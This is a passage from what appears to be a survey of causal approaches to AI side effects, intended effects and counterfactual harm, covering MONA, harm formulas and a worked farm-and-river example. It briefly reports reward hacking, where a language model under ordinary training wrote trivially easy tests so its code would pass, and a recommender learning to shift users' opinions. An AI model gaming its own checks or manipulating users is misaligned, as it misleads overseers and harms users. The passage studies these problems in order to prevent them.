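If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, a player who loses to it comes to overrate maces and also learns something about how to use them. The system's data include no players who learned to use a mace but kept their original opinion, so the data can't show whether players buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them. If the system adopts the second explanation, it predicts a mace sale even with the original opinion restored, and it pushes the mace as before.

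Opinion and knowledge each lead to the purchase by a separate path, so there is no recanting witness here. But the theorem of Avin and colleagues allows for experiments that set opinion and knowledge independently, whereas the company can only choose opponents. The farm's perfectly regular records were limited in the same way, because they contained no rainy days with the pump on.

In a discussion of the post, the researchers who introduced the instrumental control incentive agreed that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control. They had added "instrumental" to the name partly to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the mace case was worse than ordinary influence, because the agent could learn to behave just as if it were deliberately manipulating the player's opinion.

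Another comment gives a case in which the method does help. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a visitor who does not follow a link leaves. Visitors follow a link to a cat post half the time. They follow a first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them fond enough of pandas to follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore average 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the system holds the visitor's tastes at their original values, it predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and shows cat posts. If every available post changed people's opinions, though, any choice the system made would change them.

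### Cutting the path to later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to rewards that arrive over time. The method aims to prevent an agent from using an early action to make a later reward easier to get by illegitimate means. It trains the agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, but the paper proves that under MONA the incentive covers only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

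In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

The method blocks every path through the agent's later rewards, so the designer does not have to decide which parts of the world are delicate. It also blocks good strategies that the overseer does not understand, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. The path through the overseer remains open, so the agent has an incentive to make an action look more promising than it is. Approval must also be based on forecast outcomes, because in experiments where it depended on actual outcomes, the agent could again learn to exploit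 its reward over several steps.

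## Side effects that count only when they harm someone

On a dry, cool day, the farmer's pump lowers the river but no fish die. A penalty on every change would still apply. Under the fourth proposal there would be no penalty, because most downstream changes are harmless and an agent only has to avoid those that leave someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The best-known version of this idea in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not done it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula for structural causal models. The formula measures how well off the affected person, whom the paper calls the user, is by her own utility, and the agent may have quite different aims.

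### The shortfall in each case

Let U be the user's utility, a₀ the default action and Y(a₀) the outcome under the default. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(a₀, y*) − U(a, y)),

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced in this case. The probabilities come from the usual three steps for a counterfactual (abduction, action and prediction). The maximum with zero means that only cases where the default would have been better contribute. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of an action gives its expected harm, which an agent can calculate before acting.

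Suppose the user is a fish whose utility is 1 if it lives and 0 if it dies, and the default is to leave the pump off. On the Tuesday when the pump ran and the fish died, the harm was 1. On a dry, cool day, the harm is 0, however low the river gets. Over all days, the expected harm of constant pumping is 0.35, the same as its total effect on the fish, because pumping never saves a fish that would have died. Expected harm and total effect differ when an action helps in some cases and hurts in others.

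### Two treatments with the same success rate

In the main example of Richens and colleagues, half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. With Treatment 2, 80% also recover, but the other 20% die from an allergic reaction to it.

The causal model has three independent exogenous variables for each patient:

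- whether the patient is robust enough to recover untreated (probability 0.5);
- whether the patient is resistant to treatment 1 (probability 0.4);
- whether the patient is allergic to treatment 2 (probability 0.2).

Untreated patients recover if they are robust. With treatment 1, they recover if they are robust or not resistant. With treatment 2, they recover if they are not allergic.

Anyone who dies after treatment 1 was not robust and would have died without it, so treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, half of whom were robust, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

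| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Here that difference is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. They propose maximising U − λh instead, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. With any λ above zero, the agent prefers treatment 1.

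A randomised trial would not distinguish the treatments either, because the recovery rate would be 80% with either treatment and 50% without. As with Ted's lung cancer, these rates only show that the expected harm is somewhere from 0 to 0.2. To narrow this range, doctors need to know something about the mechanism, for example that the deaths after treatment 2 are caused by an allergy and not by the disease.

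Aversion to harm also differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return never picks the free $10. It does better by rescaling the investment if its risk aversion is low, and by cancelling if it is high. The variance includes market swings that Alice would have faced anyway. An assistant that subtracts expected harm takes the $10 once its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a small aversion to harm gives little protection.

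### What an agent without counterfactuals can get wrong

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that occurs, as standard rewards, costs and risk-adjusted returns do. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has lower expected harm and at least as high an expected utility for the user.

Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which a policy that is optimal for that objective is strictly harmful. Retraining the agent in the changed environment does not remove the problem. By contrast, maximising U − λh never leads to a strictly harmful action, provided λ is above zero. The theorem assumes that

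- the agent has at least two actions besides the default;
- among these three actions, the best outcome of each is better for the user than the worst outcome of any other;
- the action and the outcome have no unobserved common causes;
- the change affects only how the outcome depends on the action, the context and chance.

The second assumption is mild. It would fail, for instance, if a patient preferred dying with treatment to surviving without it.

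The theorem shows that a bad environment exists, but not that an agent is likely to encounter one. An action is strictly harmful only if some alternative has at least as much expected utility, so an agent that maximises the user's own expected utility can choose a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie, as the two treatments do. Agents with other objectives can choose one even without a tie.

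Richens and colleagues give an example based on trials of the drug aripiprazole. In their fitted model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. An agent that penalises variance would also choose a lower dose. But if outcomes varied widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses, this agent would choose a dose with both less benefit and more harm than the most effective one. The harm figures rely on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which no trial can check.

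### Harm along chosen paths

The basic formula fails when something else would have caused the same loss or a larger one. Suppose Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1 of it. If she had not, a better thief called Eve would have taken the full $2, but Eve cannot rob someone who has just been robbed. Bob ends up $1 better off than he would be under the default, in which Alice does nothing, so by the formula, Alice did not harm him.

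The appendix to *Counterfactual harm* therefore adds a path-specific version. In this version, the default action affects the default outcome only along chosen paths, and the blocked arrows transmit the values their variables actually had. (The path-specific objective for training agents instead held the blocked influence at its default value.) Blocking the effect of Alice's theft on Eve gives a world in which neither robs Bob and he has $2, so Alice harmed him by $1.

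But suppose that Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to spare him the torture. The causal model is the same as for the theft, with different labels. Most people would say that Alice did not harm Bob overall, and including all paths gives the same result. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are different kinds of harm, and that whoever asks about harm has to specify which paths matter.

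### Actual causation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a definition that does not require anyone to choose paths. It relies on *actual causation*, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. They use Halpern's modified definition, a revision of one he had developed with Pearl, and state it as a contrast. X = x, rather than X = x′, is an actual cause of outcome o, rather than o′, if three conditions hold:

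- **AC1:** X = x and o both happened.
- **AC2:** there is a set W of variables such that, if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values, the outcome would have been o′.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it would do.

When W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary "but for" test, which is met if the outcome would not have happened without the cause. W is needed when a second cause would have produced the outcome anyway. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the "but for" test fails. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack was an actual cause of his death.

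For harm, Beckers and colleagues add a single variable for the whole outcome, a utility u for each of its values and a *default utility* d. An action that led to outcome o harms someone if

- **H1:** u(o) is below d;
- **H2:** for some alternative action and some better outcome o′, taking the action rather than the alternative caused o rather than o′.

The action *strictly* harms them if, in addition, the alternative would not really have led to anything worse than o (**H3**).

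### A car that hits the fence

One of their examples shows how the two accounts differ. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on the motorway. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car does not alert him. It steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

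If the default action is to do nothing, Bob's utility under it is 0. By the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, steering into the fence then caused him no harm and gave him a benefit of 0.5.

The car harmed Bob by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Bob's car did not hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and remove the turn into the fence, Bob is unhurt, so the turn caused his injury. With a default utility of 1, the case meets H1 and H2 but not H3, because doing nothing would actually have led to a worse crash. The harm was therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob may reply that he would have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding an alert to the model as a third option makes the harm strict.

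Richens and colleagues can also get a harm of 0.5 here, either by blocking the path from the fence to the other car or by making the alert the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who can choose the paths freely can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that, under a fixed rule, too much counts as harm. They describe a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction is an actual cause of the death and counts as harm, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

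The two treatments raise a similar difficulty. Suppose d is the utility of survival and all three options are alternatives to one another. Treatment 1 then harms the 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16% of patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% who are allergic to it and would have survived treatment 1. The treatments therefore no longer differ in how many patients they harm. They differ again if the modeller compares each treatment only with no treatment, but then the modeller has chosen a default action after all.

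Computing actual causes is also slow, because it can require checking every action with every set of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough to make this practical, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses.

### An early experiment with actual causes

In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) trained an agent to avoid causing harm. The agent goes camping in a dry forest and gets a reward of 10 for choosing a safe campsite or 20 for an unsafe one that is easier to reach. A fire at the unsafe site burns the forest down, which subtracts 100 from the reward. There is also a pyromaniac who has a 10% chance of burning the forest down at each step, so the forest eventually burns whatever the agent does. The total reward is therefore −90 for camping safely and −80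 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary reward maximiser chooses the unsafe site and burns the forest down.

Herlau's agent had a causal graph of the example. After each fire, it identified the actual causes and estimated its blame for each one from how much earlier its actions had made that cause happen. Its penalty was 100 times the largest blame score. Over 50 training runs, Herlau's agents averaged −90 because they camped safely, while agents using standard Q-learning averaged −80. Herlau's agents estimated their blame at about 0.99 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire.

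Herlau acknowledges that in a world this small, a designer could have just penalised unsafe camping. The designer also had to supply the graph and say which event was bad. Still, the example shows clearly how the definitions differ. With safe camping as the default, the forest burns down either way, so the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero.

Herlau used the older Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows W to take values it did not have. Even if the pyromaniac also lit a fire, we can suppose he did not, and the campfire then counts as a cause. The modified definition forbids this, so when both fires are lit, the campfire alone is only part of a cause. In this example, the choice of definition affects whether the agent's own action is a cause by itself, although Herlau considered the practical differences between such definitions tiny.

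### Whose harm, and compared with what

All of these definitions require someone's utility. If the user is the farmer, the dead fish do not count as harm. Beckers and colleagues usually use the utility of the person affected, but they allow exceptions. For example, one might use a parent's view of what is good for a child to judge whether the parent harms the child by refusing it ice cream.

When an action affects several individuals, the modeller must also choose between one utility function for all of them and one for each. Suppose the pump kills a fish but also refills a dry pond and saves a frog. If one utility function adds the two lives together, the gain cancels the loss and there is no harm. If each animal has its own function, the fish has suffered a harm of 1. Beckers and colleagues doubt that it is always appropriate to add up individual harms weighted by their probabilities.

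The default can determine whether an action counts as harm, even when everyone agrees on the utilities. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal model is the same in both cases. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. For example, they suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia causes harm may really disagree about the default.

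They do object to using an action as the default. A doctor who follows clinical guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the drug, so the right comparison is with no treatment. That comparison gives the expected answer, but it cannot be derived from their formula.

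### Harm that no experiment can measure

The trial of the two treatments left a range of possible harms, as is usual. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue that even a perfect trial gives only bounds on harm, and that pairwise comparisons of harm can form a cycle. Their invented example has three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

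| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics give a better outcome than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. Weak antibiotics give a better outcome than strong ones for a proportion in the same range. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who changed the treatment whenever at least half of the patients would gain could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

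This result depends on counting the people harmed and ignoring how much each one loses, whereas the formula of Richens and colleagues weighs the size of the loss. It also depends on changing the baseline at each step. If no treatment is the default throughout, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients and weak ones harm at least two thirds, so there is no circle.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a treatment has lower average utility than standard care. A trial can measure this harm, and the measure always ranks treatments consistently. But it gives the same result for the two treatments that Richens and colleagues wanted to tell apart.

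*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) raises a different problem, in which a person must play with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer, but if the two spins are independent, switching to it would save 6/42 of players and kill 5/42 who would have survived with the other gun. With the six-chamber gun as the default, an agent that maximises U − λh therefore keeps the more dangerous gun whenever λ is above 0.2. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each outcome as random and comparing the chances of survival with each gun. The seven-chamber gun then looks better for everybody. *Counterfactual harm* assumed that the exogenous variables fix every outcome. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) drops that assumption and extends Pearl's account of counterfactuals to worlds with genuine chance.

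Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend such utilities in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release people before trial or demand cash bail. Bail prevents the rearrest of 6/42 of these people but causes the rearrest of another 5/42. A judge who gives extra weight to harm done by the state might reasonably release them, even though slightly more people would be rearrested.

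Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, as long as they rank complete sets of outcomes, including what would have happened under each alternative. Violations of the axioms arise when someone considers only the outcomes that occur. They also show that averaging first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest, removes the extra weight on harm under mild conditions.

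Harm can be coherently defined and still not be measurable. According to Koch and colleagues, experiments can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if it is additive, meaning that it never depends on how one person's outcomes under different actions are related. A penalty on harm does depend on that relationship, which is why the two treatments had identical recovery rates but different harms.

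Newer definitions change the baseline for comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions at each time step, rather than comparing every action with a single default. If one action is better on average, its *harm rate* is the share of individuals who would do worse with it than with the other, and its *harm value* is their expected loss. Both measures still depend on two outcomes for the same individual, so the measurement problem remains.

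*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm using the agent's own model of the world. It measures the harm that this model predicts a different decision would have caused in a case where a baseline decision caused none. A farmer who wrongly believes that fish thrive in warm, shallow water expects no harm from pumping, so the measured harm is zero however many fish die.

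## One example judged by all four definitions

Most of the examples so far come from researchers arguing for one definition or against another, so they rarely apply all four to the same action. The river model allows this comparison once a few details are fixed. The farmer now decides the evening before, without a forecast, so the only choices are to pump or to leave the pump off, which is the default. As before, it rains on 30% of days and half of all days are hot. A fishery owner downstream has a utility of 1 if the fish live and 0 if they die.

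The model comes in three versions, which differ in what the farmer gains from pumping and in who else has a pump.

### The plain river

The farmer's utility is U = G − 0.2 × A, the crop minus the cost of pumping. Pumping is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and leaving the pump off is worth 0.3, so the farmer pumps.

Compared with the default, pumping lowers the river on 70% of days and kills fish on 35%. If each change adds 1 to the distance and changes to the crop don't count, the expected distance is 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05. Pumping is worth 0.8 − 1.05β, and the farmer stops pumping once β exceeds about 0.48.

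The farmer intends neither the low river nor the fish deaths, because no path of arrows leads from either to the farmer's utility. As before, the farmer intends the crop to grow on dry days, and Ashton's oblique intent also covers the low river but not the fish deaths.

Suppose a designer declares both the river level and the fish delicate. Neither appears in U, so pumping still has a value of 0.8 under the path-specific objective, and the declaration does not make the fish any safer.

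The fishery owner loses 1 on every dry, hot day and would have lost nothing with the pump off, so the expected harm is 0.35. Both definitions of harm count this loss as harm, because the fish would have lived without the pumping, and they agree on the amount. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures how far the person's utility falls below the lower of the default utility and the utility of the alternative outcome. If the default is that the fish live, both of these utilities are 1, so the harm on such a day is 1. A farmer who subtracted λ times the owner's expected harm from U would stop pumping once λ exceeded about 1.43.

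### A ford worth crossing

In the second version, a low river exposes a ford that saves the farmer a long detour. The ford is worth 0.5 to the farmer, and the cost of pumping has risen to 0.8, so U = G + 0.5 × L − 0.8 × A. Pumping is worth 1 + 0.35 − 0.8 = 0.55, and leaving the pump off is worth 0.3.

With the river level held at its default value, the ford never opens and pumping is worth only 0.2, so a farmer with the path-specific objective leaves the pump off. The objective changes the farmer's choice whenever pumping costs between 0.7 and 1.05. Below that range the crop alone justifies pumping, and above it pumping isn't worthwhile even when the ford is counted.

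The designer has to mark the right variable as delicate. If only the fish are marked, pumping is still worth 0.55, because the fish do not affect the reward. If the river level is marked, the pump stays off and the fish live, even though the objective does not include them.

The farmer also intended to lower the river. If the river were guaranteed to run low on dry days without pumping, leaving the pump off would be worth 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, which is more than 0.55. Guaranteeing this on only the cool dry days or only the hot ones would give 0.475, which is too low, so the guarantee has to cover both. The crop passes the same test, but the fish deaths do not, because guaranteeing dead fish would leave the value of not pumping at 0.3.

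In this version, the intention test and the path-specific objective make the same comparison, because the values of the ford and the crop add up. The test adds the ford's 0.35 to the value of leaving the pump off, and the objective subtracts it from the value of pumping. In the market example, the values multiplied instead, since the farmer's crop sold for twice the price after the neighbour's failed. Pumping cost 1.5, and the farmer gained 0.5 by doing it on a dry day. Guaranteeing the farmer's own crop with the pump off would have been worth more, 1, so no minimal set of reasons includes the neighbour's failure. The farmer therefore did not intend that failure by the definition of Ward and colleagues, yet a farmer following the path-specific objective would leave the pump off.

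The changes from the default are the same as on the plain river, but a β of about 0.24 is now enough to stop the farmer, because pumping has a smaller advantage. If the designer counts opening the ford as part of the task, the low river is exempt and the threshold rises to about 0.71.

The owner's expected harm is still 0.35, whatever the farmer's reasons. But suppose the owner also uses the ford and values it at 0.5. Pumping then leaves the owner 0.5 better off on dry, cool days and 0.5 worse off on dry, hot ones. The two kinds of day are equally common, so pumping does not change the owner's expected utility. The formula of Richens and colleagues still gives an expected harm of 0.175 and an equal expected benefit. The owner therefore has a reason to object to the pumping if they give extra weight to harm, but not if they care only about the average.

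### A neighbour who pumps instead

The third version returns to the plain river's utility, with no ford, but adds a neighbour who pumps from the same stretch of river whenever the farmer does not. Let B be the neighbour's pump:

B = 1 − A and L = max(A, B) × (1 − R).

One of the two pumps is always running, so the river is low on every dry day and fish die with probability 0.35 whatever the farmer does. Pumping has no total effect on the river or the fish, so the penalty for changing them is zero and the farmer pumps at any β. Using the starting state as the baseline would not help, because if the river was high the evening before, both options incur the same expected penalty of 1.05β. The designer could include the neighbour's pump in the distance, since the farmer's pumping keeps it off, but that would not protect any fish.

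On one dry, hot day, the farmer pumped, the neighbour's pump was off, and the fish died. If we keep the neighbour's pump off and remove the farmer's pumping, the river stays high and the fish live, so the farmer's pumping was an actual cause of their death. The neighbour's pump plays the same role as the cannonball in the Batman example. Halpern (2015) proves in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that anything that is part of a cause by the modified definition is also a cause by the two earlier versions, so all three give the same answer here, unlike in Herlau's forest.

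*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the usual term *preemption* for cases where one cause keeps another from operating, and *overdetermination* for cases where both operate. If the neighbour pumped every day regardless, the farmer's total effect on the fish would still be zero. But the neighbour's pump would actually be on, and holding it on would not save the fish. The farmer's pumping would be only part of a cause, together with the neighbour's.

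In their basic forms, the two definitions of harm disagree about the neighbour case. The fish would have died even with the pump off, so by the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, the farmer did not harm the owner. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the farmer did harm the owner, because the pumping caused the owner's utility to fall from a default of 1 to 0. The harm is also strict, because the outcome would have been no worse with the pump off. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Their intuition is that the drone harmed the refugees.

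Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by restricting the paths, as they did for Alice's theft from Bob. If they block the arrow from the farmer's pump to the neighbour's, the neighbour's pump keeps its actual value, off, so the direct harm on a dry, hot day is 1. Pearl's natural direct effect would keep the neighbour's pump at its default value, on, so the farmer's pumping would make no difference.

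With all paths included, the basic formula also gives different harms for the two pumpers. If the farmer stays at home and the neighbour pumps on a dry, hot day, the neighbour does a harm of 1, because the farmer would not have stepped in. The farmer does no harm by pumping, because the neighbour would have pumped instead. Under actual causation, whoever pumped caused the deaths, and the farmer's decision to stay at home is not a cause.

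As on the plain river, the farmer does not intend the deaths, and a path-specific objective that protects the river and the fish changes nothing. The poacher may not intend them either, because under the definition of Ward and colleagues nobody intentionally causes an outcome they believe they cannot affect. If running the pump is free and the poacher knows about the neighbour, he does not intentionally kill the fish, even though he wants them dead and his own pump kills them. If he does not know about the neighbour, he kills them intentionally.

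The neighbour can also reveal an intention by actually providing the guarantee that is only hypothetical in the intention test. If the farmer with the ford had such a neighbour, leaving the pump off would be worth 0.65, because the neighbour would open the ford on dry days. Pumping would still be worth 0.55, so the farmer would stop pumping.

### What the verdicts disagree about

In the table, the penalty covers the river level and the fish but not the crop, and the path-specific objective protects the river level and the fish.

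| | Plain river | With the ford | With the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of pumping and of not pumping | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
| Changes from the default | low river, dead fish | low river, dead fish | neither |
| Penalty stops the pump | if β is above 0.48 | if β is above 0.24 | never |
| Low river intended | no | yes | no |
| Fish deaths intended | no | no | no |
| Choice under the path-specific objective | pump | leave off | pump |
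| Expected harm to the owner, all paths | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Harm by actual causation on a dry, hot day | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these differences depend on facts. Two people who use the same definition will still disagree about the total effect if they disagree about whether the neighbour would have pumped. The neighbour's habits are evidence, but nobody can observe what the neighbour would have done on a day when the farmer pumped. Whether the farmer wanted the ford is also a question of fact, about the farmer's mind.

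Other differences are about values. The model does not determine β or λ, whether a low river matters when no fish die, or whose utility counts. The choice of default often depends on a view about what people are entitled to, as it did with the waiter's tip. Someone who thinks the farmer has first claim to the river could take pumping as the default, and the owner would then suffer no harm.

The remaining differences arise mostly because the definitions are used to answer different questions. The total effect is the right guide for deciding whether to penalise pumping when the neighbour is waiting to take over, since stopping the farmer would mean a loss of 0.5 and save no fish. An agent that penalised itself for every harm it actually caused would leave the pump off at any λ above 1.43. It would lose the crop on dry days, and the neighbour would still kill the fish.

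After the fish have died, the owner may ask who is to blame. Judged by the total effect, nobody harmed the owner, because the neighbour left the pump off and the farmer made no difference. That is a strange answer. Actual causation identifies the farmer, so it is a better starting point for a compensation claim. Intention is a separate question that might affect how severely to judge the farmer.

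The path-specific objective is meant to remove an agent's incentive to bring about certain outcomes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish this from trying not to influence a state and from trying to keep it constant. The farmer had no motive for lowering the plain river, so the objective allows the pumping even if the fish are important. A designer who wants to save those fish has to add a penalty or give the owner's harm some weight.

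One disagreement is about what harm means. Beckers and colleagues want one definition that leaves less to the modeller. Richens and colleagues compare asking whether an action was harmful to asking how beneficial a treatment is when the untreated patients in a trial received extra care, which can be answered with or without correcting for the effect of that care. No theorem will settle this, since Halpern admits he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one rather than a useful one.

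The neighbour case supports the view that there is more than one kind of harm, because the useful answer before the pumping differs from the one afterwards. But a modeller could still choose the paths to suit a verdict. Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out paths that run through other people's actions when the question is how harmful an act is in itself. Under this rule, the farmer would be responsible, but whoever applies it has to decide when that is the right question.

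## Whether taking an action is an intervention

All the conclusions about the river rely on do(A=a), which replaces the pump's function with a constant. This assumes that the farmer's choice comes from outside the model, that it directly changes only whether the pump runs, and that the river, the fish and the neighbour respond to their causes as before. If any of these assumptions is false, all four definitions of a side effect use the wrong list of consequences.

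### Acts and actions

A farmer's decision to pump has causes, such as dry weather, habit and the price of diesel. Pearl deals with this by distinguishing an *act* from an *action*. An act is what an onlooker sees. It has causes, other people can predict it, and it is evidence about what caused it, so a neighbour who hears the pump can infer that the day is dry. An action is an option that someone is still considering, and the farmer learns nothing about the weather by imagining the pump running.

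*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) compares this to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that raising my arm differs from watching it rise. Many causes may lead someone to throw a ball at some pins, but we can see the throw as aimed at the pins only if we briefly set those causes aside. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that assigning probabilities to one's own options does not help one choose between them, but he does not claim that it is always incoherent.

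Confusing the two views causes errors in a system that predicts the results of its own choices. Suppose a program learns from the records of a farmer who pumps only on dry days, then takes over the pump with no information about the weather. If it treats its own decision to pump as an observation, it will infer that the day is dry and estimate the risk to the fish as 0.5, as in the records. But its decision did not depend on the weather, so the risk is still 0.35.

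*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this mistake in sequence models, which learn to continue a series of observations and actions. When a model conditions on an action it generated, it correctly infers what the action will cause, but wrongly treats the action as evidence about what came before it. Treating the action as an intervention removes only the mistaken inference. If the program can observe the sky, conditioning and intervening give the same result. Ortega (2014) had already concluded, in an essay on subjectivity, that Bayesian probability needs causal interventions to model agency.

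People can also be wrong about whether their choices come from outside the model. If Cheryl feels that she chose her banana freely but was following a craving caused by her potassium deficiency, the do-calculation understates her risk of a migraine that day.

### Fixing an action or choosing a rule

Setting the pump to a constant is a *hard* intervention, which removes the arrow from rain to the pump. A rule such as "run the pump only on dry days" is a *soft* intervention, which keeps that arrow and may add others.

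Suppose the farmer pumps only on dry, cool days, which make up 35% of days. The crop then grows with probability 0.65 and no fish die. If the farmer instead pumped on a random 35% of days, the crop would grow with probability 0.545 and fish would die on about 12% of days. The pump runs equally often in both cases, so a policy's side effects depend on what the decision responds to as well as on how often the agent takes each action.

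*Subjective Causality* (2024) builds rules like this out of hard interventions. Its basic actions set some variables to chosen values, and "if … then … else" combines these actions into larger ones. For example, when it is not dry, the action "if it is dry, run the pump" becomes the trivial action, which sets no variables.

The trivial action differs from do(A=0). If the farmer habitually pumps on dry days, the trivial action leaves the habit in place, and fish die on 35% of days. Under do(A=0), the pump stays off and no fish die. A designer who makes "doing nothing" the default has to decide which of the two it means.

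### One switch, two changes

Suppose the pump shares a circuit with an aerator, a machine that adds oxygen to the water at the fishery. The circuit cannot power both, so starting the pump turns the aerator off. Fish die on hot days if the river is low or the aerator is off. In the farmer's model, the aerator always runs.

This is a *fat-hand* intervention, as if a hand pressing one switch were so large that it also pressed a second switch. The table gives the probability that fish die when the farmer starts the pump, with and without the release of water from the reservoir.

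| | No release | Release keeps the river high |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer's model: pump on | 0.35 | 0 |
| Reality: pump on, aerator off | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model underestimates the risk and is even more misleading about the remedy, because the district would release the water expecting to save all the fish and would save none.

A randomised experiment would not reveal the problem by itself. If the farmer tossed a coin each day to decide whether to start the pump, the farmer would correctly find that using the switch raises the risk to the fish from 0 to 0.5. But the farmer would probably blame the low river for the whole increase, even though the risk would be 0.35 with the pump on a separate circuit.

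The model needs a variable for the switch, with arrows to both the pump and the aerator. Using the switch is then an ordinary intervention on the switch, though still not on the pump. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, point out a circularity in establishing that an action is an intervention on X. We have to know that the action affects everything else only through X, which already requires a causal model. They propose starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable.

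*Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) instead represents an action as a map from one state of the whole system to another. The state determines both the exogenous variables and which mechanisms are active. An action can therefore change the pump and the aerator together, but the modeller has to specify how the action changes the entire state.

### Whether mechanisms can change separately

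Even an action with a single target is an intervention only if it leaves the other functions unchanged. Philosophers call this property *modularity*. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl 2013, first published in 1994) shows why modularity is useful. Decision theorists often give each action its own probability distribution over outcomes, but the distributions for two actions do not determine what would happen if someone took both. In a modular causal model, we can replace both functions and calculate the result, as we did for pumping and releasing water from the reservoir.

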